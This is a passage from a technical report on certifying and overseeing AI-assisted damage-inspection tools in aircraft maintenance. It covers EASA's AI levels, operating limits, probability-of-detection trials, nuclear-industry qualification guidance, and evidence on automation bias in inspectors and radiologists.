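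| Decision | Who makes it | Who can reverse it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use drone photographs for this inspection | Maintenance organisation, within the approved maintenance data | Maintenance organisation, at any time | Maintenance organisation |
| Set the score above which the software marks damage | A named engineering manager | The same manager, for later inspections | Maintenance organisation |
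| Accept the photographs as sharp and complete | Inspector | Inspector, by ordering another drone flight | Inspector |
| Mark an area as possible damage | Software | Inspector, before closing the task | Inspector for the verdict, maintenance organisation for the choice of tool |
| Treat an unmarked area as sound | Inspector, after viewing every photograph | Inspector or a second inspector, before release | Inspector |
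| Judge damage allowable, or order a closer look or repair | Inspector, using the approved maintenance data | Inspector or a second inspector, before release | Inspector |
| Agree to the repair of a new defect | Airworthiness management organisation | Airworthiness management organisation, before the repair starts | Airworthiness management organisation |
| Release the aircraft to service | Certifying staff | The airline, by grounding the aircraft | Certifying staff for the release, maintenance organisation for the work |

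The decision about unmarked areas will come under the most pressure. Say the drone takes 600 photographs, the software marks damage on 40 of them, and the inspector spends 30 seconds on each one viewed. Viewing all 600 takes five hours, while viewing only the marked ones takes 20 minutes. Almost all the time the software could save comes from skipping the other 560. If the inspector views everything, the drone may still be worth having because nobody has to climb to the top of the tail, but a manager who bought the software to save inspection hours will be disappointed.

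Skipping those photographs would also change the tool's AI level, on a strict reading of EASA's definitions. Software that only marks areas for the inspector provides information, which is Level 1A. If it also suggests whether the damage is allowable, it supports a decision, which is Level 1B. Once the organisation treats unmarked areas as sound without a person viewing them, the software is making an automatic decision, and the tool is at least Level 2A. Level 2A requires that the inspector be able to check every decision, which is impossible if the system deletes the unmarked photographs to save storage. EASA doesn't discuss this case, and a supplier could argue that its software only sorts information. The organisation should still classify the tool by what happens to the unmarked areas, because that determines whether anyone can catch a missed defect.

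The certifying engineer can refuse to release the aircraft, but unless they open the photographs themselves, they depend on the inspection record. The record should therefore show which photographs the inspector viewed, which marks they rejected and why, any damage they added, and which software version and threshold they used. If it shows that the inspector viewed 600 photographs in 15 minutes, the engineer has good reason to ask for another inspection before signing.

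### How much authority to allow

The European Cockpit Association opposes giving AI any operational authority. It told Halldale that its warning reflects the technology's current maturity, which leaves room for a different view later, but it also said that people must always keep full oversight and ultimate responsibility. One of its concerns is that a system might reach the limits of the conditions it was designed for and invent an answer without telling the user.

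The association's position would allow Level 1 on EASA's scale and rule out Levels 2B and 3. At Level 2A, a system that carries out a pilot's or mechanic's decision could be acceptable, but one that makes the decision itself would not be, even though EASA considers that the user keeps full authority at this level.

The association represents pilots, who have a direct interest because EASA's example of Level 2B is a virtual co-pilot for an aircraft with a reduced crew. Its caution is reasonable in maintenance too, where a wrong decision can stay hidden for many flights. But a rule about formal authority would not be enough, because a hangar could comply with it while showing inspectors only the marked photographs.

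EASA is opening the higher levels in stages and limits how safety-critical an AI function may be at any level. It will initially exclude supervised learning from the two highest assurance levels, which apply where a failure would do the most harm. For unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in data without labelled answers, it will accept only the lowest assurance level in its guidance.

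The draft of Issue 03 might loosen one of these limits. According to the blog post, a system shown to make operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than normal, unless its failure could be catastrophic. This would account for the possibility that a tool finds damage inspectors now miss. The Cockpit Association wants AI to meet the same standards as any other system, so it may well see the change as a concession.

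It is unclear how soon any of this will reach service. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and expects 3B in 2050. In 2024 EASA thought that existing technology might be enough for Levels 1 and 2A, but that 2B and above would probably need breakthroughs in communication and reasoning. That judgement is now more than two years old. In maintenance, the need for a human signature is a more lasting obstacle than the technology, because better software won't remove it.

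Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, treats an AI system's level of autonomy as only one of the characteristics that affect whether a site can adopt it. Others include how well the wider plant tolerates an AI failure, whether automatic monitors or people can intervene, how people and the AI interact, and how competent the staff and organisation are. Adelard recommends studying the whole system before analysing the hazards of the AI component.

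It also states that operators may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who can recognise and diagnose the AI's faults as they emerge. A licence to inspect structures doesn't prepare someone for that role. Adelard notes that, in nuclear plants, checking an AI's output may be more feasible during design and maintenance than during operation. Aircraft maintenance has a similar advantage, since a hangar inspector can fetch a ladder and look at the dent, while a pilot on final approach can't make that kind of check.

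Adelard's approach helps explain why a tool with a low AI level may still need close oversight. If a Level 2A tool orders the wrong pump, the mechanic will notice that it doesn't fit, and the result is a delay. A Level 1A tool has no authority, but if it leaves a crack unmarked and the inspector relies on it, there may be no other check before the aircraft flies.

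## Setting the tool's operating limits and proving it works within them

A tool's operating limits are the conditions in which staff may use it, such as the structure, material, defect type and sensor. Even a tool with no authority needs them, because an image model produces a result for almost any picture, including one of a structure its developers never considered. The maintenance organisation has to write limits that an inspector can check at the aircraft, and somebody has to show that the tool finds enough defects within them.

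### From intended use to a work card

EASA's 2024 concept paper distinguishes a system's operational domain from its operational design domain. The operational domain covers the conditions in which people may use the whole system, which for the rudder tool includes the heater, camera, software and inspector. The operational design domain covers the conditions for which developers built the learned component, here the model that reads the image. The hangar's air temperature belongs to the operational domain. The model receives only the image, whose contrast depends on that temperature, so its design domain has to specify contrast.

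Developers derive both from the concept of operations. They first list the physical conditions in each scenario of use, which make up the operational domain. They then break the system into functions, identify the ones the model performs, and work out how each physical condition changes the data that reaches the model. EASA gives limited guidance on this second step. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a procedure for it and demonstrates it on a collision-avoidance system.

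The two domains needn't match. EASA allows a narrower design domain if the model performs well in only part of the range. In exceptional cases, the design domain can be wider, because training on more varied data may improve the model. For example, a developer might include blurrier images than the inspection procedure permits. The acceptable range for one condition can also depend on another. Water under a thick skin takes longer to show up after heating, so when to take the photograph depends on the skin's thickness.

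The design domain also covers how often each value occurs. If nearly all the training images came from a hangar at 20°C, the model's results at 8°C are based on very few examples, even if 8°C is within the stated range.

When the model's design domain is narrower than the operational domain, the inspection procedure has to cover the difference. For example, if the operational domain includes repaired rudders but the design domain doesn't, the work card must specify another method for inspecting the repaired areas.

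EASA observes that "operation" and "limitation" are not typical terms in maintenance, and an inspector shouldn't need to learn them. The inspector should be able to check each limit by reading a label, record or instrument. Software should measure anything a person can't judge reliably, such as image contrast. The table uses invented values to show how this might look for the rudder.

| Condition | Limit | Who or what checks it |
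|---|---|---|
| Structure and material | Listed rudder part numbers, all with carbon-fibre skins over honeycomb | Inspector, from the part's label |
| Defect type | Trapped water only | Planner, who orders another method for other damage |
| Earlier repairs | No repair patch in the picture | Inspector, from the repair record |
| Camera and software | One camera model and one software version | Software, at start-up |
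| Timing | Photograph 30 to 60 seconds after heating | Software, from a timer |
| Image quality | Contrast and sharpness above set values | Software, on every image |

A limit such as "suitable composite parts" is too vague, because two competent inspectors could disagree about what it covers. The card should also list exclusions. In its September conference paper, EASA suggested that authorities ask what a system should not be used for. An inspector is more likely to notice "do not use on bonded aluminium" than the absence of aluminium from a list of permitted materials.

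EASA expects specialists to check whether the design domain's parameters, ranges and dependencies are correct and complete. An experienced thermographer should take part, since they are more likely than a programmer to know that fresh paint can change a thermal image.

### EASA's thermography case

The developers of EASA's thermography tool, which is at AI level 1B, train it on specific structures (such as solid composite or bonded metal), materials (such as carbon fibre or aluminium) and defects. The defects include trapped water, delaminations (where layers of a composite separate) and disbonds (where glued parts come apart). EASA strictly limits each configuration of the tool to the appropriate type of structure.

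EASA compares this with the way inspectors qualify to use certain methods on certain structures. The European standard for aerospace testing staff, published by BSI, uses "approval" to mean an employer's written statement that a person has met specific requirements and has permission to operate. An organisation could issue a similar document for a tool, stating its version and the structures it may be used on.

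The comparison works well for deciding what the tool may inspect, but less well when somebody uses it outside those limits. An inspector who finds an unfamiliar core material can stop and ask, whereas the model will process the image unless its developers added a check. A model's blind spot also affects every hangar that uses the same version, while an inspector's affects only that person's work.

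EASA also compares training with calibration. In conventional non-destructive testing, the aircraft manufacturer defines a standard made up of one or more test pieces with an artificial defect of known type and size. Technicians adjust their equipment against this standard. For the AI tool, EASA would have the user train the model on a data set that the manufacturer defines, then show that the model classifies all the standard samples correctly.

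EASA's legal argument relies on rule M.A.608, which allows "verified equivalents" to the equipment in the maintenance data. EASA reads this as covering alternative inspection methods as well as equipment. An organisation could therefore use an AI tool if it showed the approving authority that the tool had equivalent detection capability.

M.A.608 is no longer the best rule to cite. Its closest current counterpart is CAO.A.050, which covers combined airworthiness organisations, approved for lighter aircraft outside airline service. The UK CAA's *CAO.A.050 Components, equipment and tools*, the British text, also permits "verified equivalents". For an airline's hangar, the relevant rule is 145.A.40, whose British text is in the UK CAA's *145.A.40 Equipment and tools*. EASA's argument still works there if the authority agrees to the AI tool as an alternative to the manufacturer's specified tool.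 But the rule covers tools and equipment, so the approved maintenance data still govern the inspection method.

Equal scores in a small trial don't prove that the AI tool is equivalent to the specified method. If each finds 27 of 30 defects, we can say with 95% confidence only that each finds at least about 76% of such defects, so one could still be considerably worse than the other. They may also miss different defects. The organisation should decide in advance how much worse the tool could be and still count as equivalent, then choose a trial large enough to detect that difference.

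### Where the calibration comparison fails

Calibration changes a few settings whose effects engineers understand. If an ultrasonic instrument responds correctly to a 3 mm hole and a 6 mm hole, engineers have good physical reason to trust its response to a 5 mm hole. They have no such reason with a trained model, so correct answers on the samples are much weaker evidence that it will be right on the cases in between.

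The thermography example also doesn't require the user to test the model on samples that weren't used in training. A model can score perfectly on its training images and still do badly on new ones, a problem called overfitting. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), guidance from a European nuclear inspection network, calls for testing on unseen data to rule this out. Elsewhere in its concept paper, EASA also asks for independent data sets for training, validation and testing. An organisation that follows the thermography example should apply that requirement as well.

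If hangars each train the model on their own images, they will have different models, and a successful trial of one does not show that another works. It would be better for the supplier to train the model once, freeze it and give every hangar the same version. Each hangar would then need to show only that its camera and procedure produce images within the model's design domain.

Artificial defects are a more serious problem. A test piece might represent a disbond with a thin plastic insert that has a regular outline, whereas a natural disbond can have ragged edges or hold moisture. The difference matters less for a conventional instrument, because the test piece only checks its sensitivity and the inspector already knows what damage looks like. An AI model learns what damage looks like only from its training examples, so if these all have neat outlines, it may miss damage with ragged ones.

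The organisation should also test the tool on natural defects from damaged or retired aircraft and report those results separately. Suppose a tool finds all 29 artificial disbonds but only 15 of 20 natural ones. Its combined detection rate is about 90% (44 of 49), but its rate on natural disbonds, the kind found in service, is only 75%.

Real data can also come from the wrong stage of an aircraft's life. *Learning defects from aircraft NDT data* (Prakash, Nieberl and colleagues, 2023) applies machine learning to inspection data from the production of fibre metal laminate, which is made of thin metal sheets bonded to layers of fibre. Such data suit quality control in the factory, but a maintenance tool would also need examples with wear, old paint and repairs.

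The manufacturer's test pieces are still worth using. If an inspector photographs one at the start of each shift, a faulty heater or the wrong lens should show up before the inspection begins.

### The mathematics of detection

Probability of detection (POD) is the chance that an inspection finds a defect of a given size. It normally rises with size, so engineers plot it as a curve. When each result is simply a hit or a miss, a common model is:

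ln[POD(a) / (1 − POD(a))] = α + β ln a

Here *a* is the defect size, and α and β are numbers chosen to fit the trial results. The fraction in brackets is the odds of detection. If a tool finds half of all 20 mm disbonds and β is 4, the odds are (a/20)⁴. The tool then finds about 6% of 10 mm disbonds and 94% of 40 mm ones. Its detection rate reaches 90% at about 35 mm.

Engineers use *a*₉₀ for the defect size at which detection reaches 90%. Because a trial includes a limited number of defects, they also calculate *a*₉₀/₉₅, a larger size at which they can claim 90% detection with 95% confidence. *a*₉₀/₉₅ is the figure to compare with the damage size that the manufacturer needs the inspection to find.

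Fitting a curve takes defects of many sizes. A simpler trial uses defects of one size and requires the tool to find all of them. If the tool's true POD is 90%, its chance of finding 29 out of 29 is 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, and a worse tool has a lower chance. Passing the trial therefore shows "90% detection at 95% confidence", meaning that a tool with a POD of 90% or less would pass less than 5% of the time. With 28 defects the chance would be 5.2%, so 29 is the smallest number that works.

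The trial can allow one miss if it includes 46 defects, or two if it includes 61. The organisation has to choose the number of defects before the trial starts, because adding more after a miss would increase the chance of passing a poor tool.

Trying again until the tool passes has the same effect. If a supplier submits ten versions, each with a true POD of 90% and each tested on fresh defects, there is about a 38% chance that at least one will find all 29 defects. An auditor should ask how many versions failed before the successful trial.

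Good tools can also often fail the no-miss trial. A tool with a true POD of 95% passes only 23% of the time, and one with 99% passes 75% of the time. A supplier confident that its tool is good might do better to pay for a larger trial that allows some misses.

The number of test specimens needed rises quickly as the limits broaden. If a supplier wants approval for four materials and three defect types, proving each of the 12 combinations separately takes 12 × 29 = 348 specimens. Even a tool with a POD of 99% in every combination would have only about a 3% chance of finding all 348 defects.

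Testing all the combinations together would be cheaper, but it could hide a complete failure in one of them. A tool that finds every defect in 11 combinations and none in the twelfth has a probability of detection (POD) of 11/12, or about 92%, over an even mix. It would meet a 90% requirement for the mix and be approved for a combination of material and defect in which it found nothing.

Narrower limits are usually the most practical answer. With 29 specimens, a supplier can seek approval for trapped water in carbon-fibre rudders and add other uses later. Specimens could also count towards several combinations if the supplier provides good evidence that the tool behaves similarly in all of them.

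Materials and defect types are only some of the conditions in a design domain. Six conditions, each divided into five bands, would make 15,625 combinations, far too many to test separately. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, read EASA's guidelines as requiring complete coverage of the design domain and proof that it has no critical gaps. EASA's own definition of completeness is less demanding, as it requires a data set to cover the whole domain "sufficiently" and leaves the developer's data requirements to specify what that means. An authority should examine those requirements closely, because a developer can make coverage look complete by requiring very little.

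### What 29 out of 29 doesn't prove

The trial needs panels without defects, a limit on false alarms, and a rule for how accurately a highlight must locate the damage, because a tool that highlights the whole of every image will find 29 defects out of 29. The tool must also use the same score threshold for marking an area in service as it did in the trial.

The calculation assumes that the specimens are independent. Twenty-nine photographs of three wet panels are closer to three specimens than to 29, because photographs of the same panel are probably similarly easy or hard to read. The defects must also resemble those found in service. If the team left out the panels on which experts couldn't agree, the trial would overstate the tool's performance.

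Even a valid result leaves considerable risk. A POD of 90% means the tool misses one defect in ten at that size, and it will generally miss more smaller ones. To show 99% detection at the same confidence, the tool would have to find all 299 defects in a trial of 299.

Repeated inspections reduce this risk less if the tool tends to miss the same defects each time. A frozen model that misses a patch of water because of an unusual paint may well miss it again at the next inspection, although the damage may have grown by then and be easier to detect. If two inspections each miss 10% of defects, only 1% escape both when the misses are independent, but the manufacturer's safety calculation shouldn't assume independence without evidence. Alternating the tool with a different method would make shared misses less likely.

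A trial of the tool alone also doesn't measure how well an inspector performs with it. The inspector may catch some of the tool's misses, or may become complacent and check less carefully. An organisation has to test the two together before claiming a combined detection rate.

### What happens outside the limits

EASA wants developers to include two kinds of monitoring in the requirements for a learned component. One checks whether conditions are within the design domain, and the other looks for input that differs from the training data (out-of-distribution data).

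Some departures from the limits are easy to recognise. If the inspector must take the photograph within 60 seconds after heating but takes it at 90, a timer is enough to detect the delay. EASA calls data outside a stated range an outlier.

A *novelty* is harder to detect because the developers left out a condition that matters, so the case falls within every stated range. Suppose an airline adopts a paint containing metal flakes, which changes how the surface gives off heat, and the design domain doesn't mention paint. The part number, timing and contrast are all acceptable, so the range checks don't detect a problem.

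Developers can try to catch such cases by measuring how far an image is from the training examples, or by running several models and looking for disagreement. But an image can resemble the training data overall and still differ in the one feature that matters, and models trained on the same images can all make the same mistake. A model's confidence score is not a reliable substitute, since it can be high even for images unlike any in the training data.

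The sampling arithmetic for defects applies here too. Recognising 29 out of 29 images with the new paint supports a recognition rate of at least 90% for that paint, at 95% confidence. The result does not extend to untested coatings. A supplier who claims that a tool "detects unfamiliar inputs" should therefore state which kinds it was tested on and how often it missed them.

If the monitor has a 5% false-warning rate, an inspector who takes 600 acceptable photographs will get about 30 unnecessary warnings. The supplier could reduce these by making the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor would then probably let through more images that the model can't read properly.

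Unfamiliar input, or out-of-distribution data, can be a problem in flight. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II*, a report on neural networks in aviation, includes such data in its safety assessment and considers how to detect it in a system that looks for other air traffic. A hangar inspection is easier to interrupt than a flight, so a maintenance tool can be more cautious.

The tool's response should depend on the limit:

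- If a measured condition is outside its range, the tool should refuse to assess the image and mark the area "not assessed". An image without highlights would look the same as one of a sound panel.
- If the monitor only suspects that the image is unfamiliar, the tool can warn the inspector, who should take another photograph or treat the area as unassessed.
- If a second photograph doesn't solve the problem, the tool should hand the area over to the inspector, who then uses the fallback method on the work card.

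Handing over to the fallback method works only if the organisation has kept the equipment, time and qualified staff to carry it out. If it hasn't, a refusal by the tool during a night shift will put pressure on the inspector to find a way around it.

### How nuclear plants qualify inspection software

The nuclear industry has more specific guidance on testing these tools. The 2021 recommended practice from ENIQ, the European Network for Inspection and Qualification, covers in-service inspections of nuclear plant components, but ENIQ says the principles can apply outside the industry. ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) added it to the list of recommended practices in May.

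Under ENIQ's method, a supplier prepares a technical justification, a written case that the inspection can find the required defects. An independent qualification body assesses this case, usually together with practical trials. For a conventional inspection, testing a few especially difficult defects may be enough, because physical reasoning and modelling show that the method should also find easier ones.

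ENIQ expects the justification for a trained model to rely more on experiments and less on physical reasoning. A defect that an ultrasonic instrument detects easily may still be difficult for the model if the training data included few like it. ENIQ therefore suggests treating under-represented defect types as possible worst cases. The supplier must also describe the training data and disclose any use of simulated or artificially varied examples.

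Conventional qualification uses open trials to test the procedure and blind trials to test the people who carry it out. ENIQ recommends a single blind trial for machine learning. The developers must not know anything about the trial data beforehand, because they could otherwise tune the model to it. The qualification body may include defects smaller than the size the tool is required to find, to see how much margin it has. For defects at or above that size, the pass mark may be 100%.

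A small trial gives limited evidence of reliability, even with a 100% pass mark. Finding 10 out of 10 defects supports a POD of only about 74% at 95% confidence. The rest of the case depends on the technical justification, which is weaker for a trained model because less physical reasoning supports it. An aviation authority that adopted ENIQ's approach should ask for the number of defects in the trial as well as the percentage found.

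ENIQ concludes that a model needs qualification however people use it, but the extent depends on the use. If an analyst examines all the data with the model's alerts on display, the model needs qualification because the alerts can influence the analyst. If the analyst looks only at the areas the model marks, qualification must focus on whether the model finds and locates defects, since the analyst relies on it to rule out defects everywhere else. For a fully autonomous model, qualification must also cover identifying the type of defect and measuring its size. ENIQ warns that even a model that only screens the data after an analyst has finished could influence people who are supposed to work independently.

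ENIQ suggests monitoring false alarms closely as a possible early sign of trouble. Most inspected areas are sound, so a model that starts to perform badly has many more opportunities to raise a false alarm than to miss a defect. This check is useful and inexpensive, but it won't detect every problem. For example, a dirty lens that reduces contrast could hide real damage while also reducing false alarms.

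Like EASA, ENIQ requires a frozen model, but it describes a setup where the qualified model continues to do the inspections while a second model learns from the new data. Nobody may use the second model's results in an inspection until that model has passed its own qualification.

The amount of testing can vary with the component. In the United States, Appendix VIII of Section XI of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code sets requirements for demonstrating inspection performance. ENIQ (2025) notes that these requirements differ between components, and supports varying the level of its own qualifications to suit the situation.

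Under ENIQ's guidance, a qualification body can also sometimes accept earlier evidence instead of requiring another expensive trial, if people have already used the model in similar settings and the supplier can show that the data it receives haven't changed. An aircraft manufacturer could therefore run one large trial for a whole fleet. A hangar with the same camera, procedure and rudder type could rely on the result after a smaller local check, but one with a different camera would first have to show that its images were equivalent.

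## Deciding when a human check is enough

A tool that passes its trial will still miss some defects, so the organisation has to decide how much of its output people should check. Qualification is formal evidence that staff can rely on a tool for a stated use without a full check. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggested as a rule of thumb that a tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. Under the same rule, the tool needs qualification at a level that matches the risk if a safety-related activity relies on the output without such verification.

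Under this rule, a human check takes the place of evidence about the tool. That is reasonable only if the check would catch the tool's mistakes.

### What "fully and independently" requires

Some outputs are easy to verify. Suppose software reads a serial number from a photograph of a part. The mechanic copies the number from the part's metal plate and compares it with the software's reading. A misread digit shows up as a mismatch, so there is little reason to qualify the software.

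Inspection images are harder to verify because a full check has to include the ones the tool left unmarked. If inspectors view only the marked images, they rely on the tool to clear the rest, so under EASA's filter the tool needs qualification for that use.

The conference paper does not define "independently". On a strict reading, the inspector must reach a verdict without using the tool's output, so the inspector cannot view the images with the tool's marks already on the screen. A supplier could argue for a looser reading, since the inspector still sees the whole image and is competent to disagree with the tool. ENIQ's nuclear guidance supports the strict reading, because it requires qualification even when an analyst examines all the data with the alerts displayed.

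Some checks only look independent. A second model trained on the same images may miss the same defects as the first. A supervisor who reads the inspector's report without opening the images can find a clerical error but not a missed crack. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, criticises inspection companies that call such supervision the "four-eyes principle", because a second person adds protection only if they actively carry out the inspection.

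### The joint miss rate

A defect gets past both the tool and the inspector only if both miss it. The chance of that is:

joint miss rate = tool's miss rate × inspector's miss rate on the defects the tool missed

Suppose a tool misses 5% of defects, and an inspector who studies every image misses 20% of the defects the tool missed. Together they miss 5% × 20% = 1% of defects. If the inspector comes to trust the tool and now misses 80% of the defects it missed, together they miss 4%, four times as many as before, even though the tool hasn't changed.

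If nobody views the unmarked images, every defect the tool misses gets through, so the joint miss rate is at least 5%. It will be higher if the inspector also dismisses some correct marks. Out of 1,000 defects, the tool marks 950 and misses 50. If the inspector wrongly rejects 2% of the 950, another 19 get through and the joint miss rate rises to 6.9%.

An organisation can't work out the joint miss rate from the average miss rates of the tool and the inspector, because some defects are hard for both to find. Suppose half of all defects are easy and half are hard. The tool misses 1% of the easy ones and 9% of the hard ones, an average of 5%. The inspector misses 4% and 36%, an average of 20%. Multiplying the averages gives 1%, but even without automation bias the true joint rate is about 1.6%, because the tool's misses are mostly hard defects, which the inspector is also more likely to miss.

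The joint miss rate also has to be compared with the inspector's miss rate working alone. If the inspector alone would miss 20%, a joint rate of 4% is a big improvement, even with an inspector who trusts the tool. If a careful inspector alone misses only 3%, the same joint rate means the tool has made the inspection worse.

### How much inspectors miss on their own

On 19 July 1989 the fan disk in the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, broke apart in flight. The debris disabled all three hydraulic systems, and more than 110 of the 296 people on board died after the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa. The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the failure to a fatigue crack that had grown from a flaw in the titanium.

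United had inspected the disk 760 flights earlier, using a fluorescent dye that seeps into cracks and glows under ultraviolet light. The board concluded that the crack was already about half an inch long and that the inspection should have found it. It blamed the miss on United's inspection procedures, which did not allow enough for human limitations. The inspector might not have turned the hanging disk far enough to see the whole bore, or might have concentrated on areas where cracks were more common. The inspection did not involve AI, and the paperwork recorded it as complete.

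The accident shows that trained people can miss a large crack in a critical part, but it doesn't show how often they do. *Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies in the Visual Inspection* (Aust and Pons, 2022) measured how accurately people inspect compressor blades. It tested 50 practitioners from an engine-maintenance company, of whom 18 were inspectors and the rest were engineers and assembly operators who also check parts. Their accuracy was 64% with borescope images, which a camera takes inside an assembled engine, 76% with photographs of single blades, and 84% when they could hold the blade and feel its edges.

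These scores are probably worse than everyday performance, because the researchers deliberately included damage close to the acceptable limit. When people saw the same blade twice, they agreed with their own earlier verdict only 82.5% of the time.

The software did worse. An image-processing program found 42% of the defects in the blade photographs, and a commercial AI prototype scored 47% on the borescope images, where it missed every bent blade. Those results are more than four years old and are a poor guide to what a current model could do. The pattern of errors is more useful. In the blade photographs, people and software both did worst on dents, so a person checking that program's output would be weakest on the same type of defect as the program. But Aust and Pons tested people and software separately, so the study doesn't show how well the two would have worked together.

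### What inspectors do once they have seen the answer

Bertović tested this with trainees in non-destructive testing and included 68 of them in her analysis. She gave them seven images of welds from a project on storing spent nuclear fuel. The images came from eddy-current testing, which detects flaws through changes in an electric current. The trainees had to check a report on the images that an automated aid had supposedly produced. The images contained 36 defect indications. The report left out three of them, gave the wrong size for two, and listed two that didn't exist.

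On average, the trainees accepted 1.75 of the aid's three misses, and every trainee accepted at least one of its seven errors. The aid missed 8.3% of the indications and the trainees failed to catch 58% of those, so the joint miss rate was 4.9%. The trainees also deleted a few correct entries, which raised the total to 5.7%. They still improved on the aid's detection, but recovered less than half of what it had missed.

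In Bertović's study of 44 trainees, screen recordings showed that those who accepted more of the aid's misses had zoomed in on fewer indications. Half the trainees had read that the aid was "almost always correct" and half that it was "not always correct", but Bertović found no difference in how the two groups rated its performance. A warning in a tool's manual is therefore unlikely to be enough.

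The experiment had no group working without the aid, so the trainees may have missed some indications because they were hard to see. The trainees had no experience evaluating data. The aid made mistakes early and often, whereas a good commercial tool might go months without an obvious error. Most of the earlier research Bertović reviews found that people catch fewer failures as an aid becomes more reliable, so her experiment could understate the problem in a hangar.

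Some evidence on how experienced professionals check AI suggestions comes from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues studied radiologists sorting mammograms into standard categories of suspicion. According to Imaging Technology News (2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, moderately experienced radiologists chose the correct category only 24.8% of the time, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*. Very experienced radiologists did so 45.5% of the time, more than 36 percentage points below their score when the suggestion was right. That gap includes the help from good suggestions as well as the harm from bad ones, so it overstates the harm.

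In a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026, ten readers reviewed 60 mammography cases without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. The readers found a median of 71% of those cancers unaided and 39% when they could see the AI's output.

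The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action*, an abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues that appears to describe the same experiment. Eye tracking showed that they looked slightly less often and for slightly less time at the cancers the AI had missed.

This study comes closest to measuring the second term in the joint miss rate. That term rose from 29% to 61%, which would raise the joint rate from about 1.5% to about 3% for a tool that misses 5% of defects. The study was a pilot with few readers, and everyone used the AI in the second round, so some other change between the rounds could have contributed. Two-thirds of the cases were cancers, far more than in real screening.

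Radiologists in a Milan study changed their decisions to follow deliberately incorrect AI advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

Other evidence favours AI assistance. In a 2025 study led by Jessie Gommers of Radboud University Medical Center, radiologists read 150 mammography examinations, half of them with cancer. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* found that they were better overall at telling cancer from healthy tissue with AI than without it. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, they spent more time on the areas the AI had flagged and less on the rest of the breast.

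This result is consistent with the July 2026 one. If the AI is usually right, directing attention to its marks improves average performance but worsens performance on the few cases it misses. Those cases matter most in aircraft maintenance, so a supplier that claims inspectors do better with its tool should also give a separate figure for the defects the tool missed.

None of these studies tested licensed aircraft inspectors, and reading mammograms differs from inspecting composite rudders. But both jobs involve searching many normal images for a rare and serious fault, so it would be optimistic to assume that inspectors are unaffected.

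### Ways to strengthen the check

The table compares four remedies for the drone inspection described earlier, which produced 600 photographs, 40 of them marked. Each photograph takes 30 seconds to view. For comparison, viewing all 600 with the marks already showing takes five hours.

| Remedy | Inspection time | Effect on this aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector reads first, then sees the marks | 5 hours, plus up to 20 minutes to review the marks | Every photograph gets an independent human verdict |
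| Blind second reading by another inspector | 10 hours, plus time to settle disagreements | Every photograph gets two independent human verdicts |
| 12 planted test photographs | 6 minutes on top of the chosen method, plus preparation | None directly, but it may keep the inspector alert |
| Viewing the marked photographs and a random 10% of the rest | 48 minutes | A missed defect has at most a 10% chance of coming up for review |

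The easiest way to get a full and independent check is to have the software hide its marks until the inspector has recorded a verdict on each photograph. The tool then acts as a second reader and can only add findings, provided that nobody deletes a human finding just because the tool didn't mark it. The Milan result suggests that people can be swayed by wrong advice, so the system should keep the original verdict, and a second inspector should review the photograph before anyone withdraws a finding.

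Inspectors may make less effort if they know the tool will check after them. Bertović looked for this effect between people and found that trainees who believed a colleague would repeat their work performed as well as when they worked alone. However, the same trainees completed both conditions in sequence, which may have hidden a difference, and they expected the second reader to be a colleague, not a machine. The case for having inspectors read first therefore rests mostly on the harm that seeing the tool's answer early can do. None of the studies described here tested reading first in a hangar.

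A blind second reading doubles the labour. If two inspectors each miss 20% of defects independently, together they miss only 4%. With the easy and hard defects used earlier, however, together they miss 6.6%, because both inspectors find the same defects difficult.

Bertović ran a related experiment in which 55 people, mostly trainees, checked an earlier inspector's report on ultrasonic images. The report was invented and left out three of 37 indications. The checkers missed significantly fewer indications than the report had, even when they had been told that its author was very experienced. They could see the earlier findings, and the report contained so many errors that they could tell it was poor. For real inspections, she recommends a stricter check in which the second person does not know what the first one found, or even who it was, and re-examines a wide area instead of only the places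 already suspected.

Organisations can plant defects by adding photographs of known damage to the inspector's queue, including some that the tool has wrongly passed. One reason is that people miss more when there is little to find, and planted defects give them more to find. Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that false negatives rise as a disease becomes rarer among the cases people read. Planted defects can also help train inspectors. In *Effect of feedback and variation in inspection reliability*, a training tool showed nine inspectors their hits, misses and false calls after every image, and their detection rates quickly improved, though the authors consider the group too small for a firm conclusion.

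If planted test photographs are blurrier than the rest, inspectors will learn to spot them instead of the damage. The software must remove them before anyone signs the record, because a planted crack left in the file could ground a sound aircraft. Mislabelling a real photograph as a test would be worse, because the software could then remove evidence of real damage.

Sampling the unmarked photographs takes little time because most of them go unseen. Suppose the tool misses 5% of defects, and an inspector views a tenth of the unmarked photographs and spots 80% of the missed defects in them. The joint miss rate falls only from 5% to 4.6%. Sampling is mainly useful for measuring the tool's performance across many aircraft, and even that takes a lot of photographs. If one unmarked photograph in 1,000 contains a missed defect, the organisation has to sample about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of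 including at least one, which takes 25 hours at 30 seconds per photograph.

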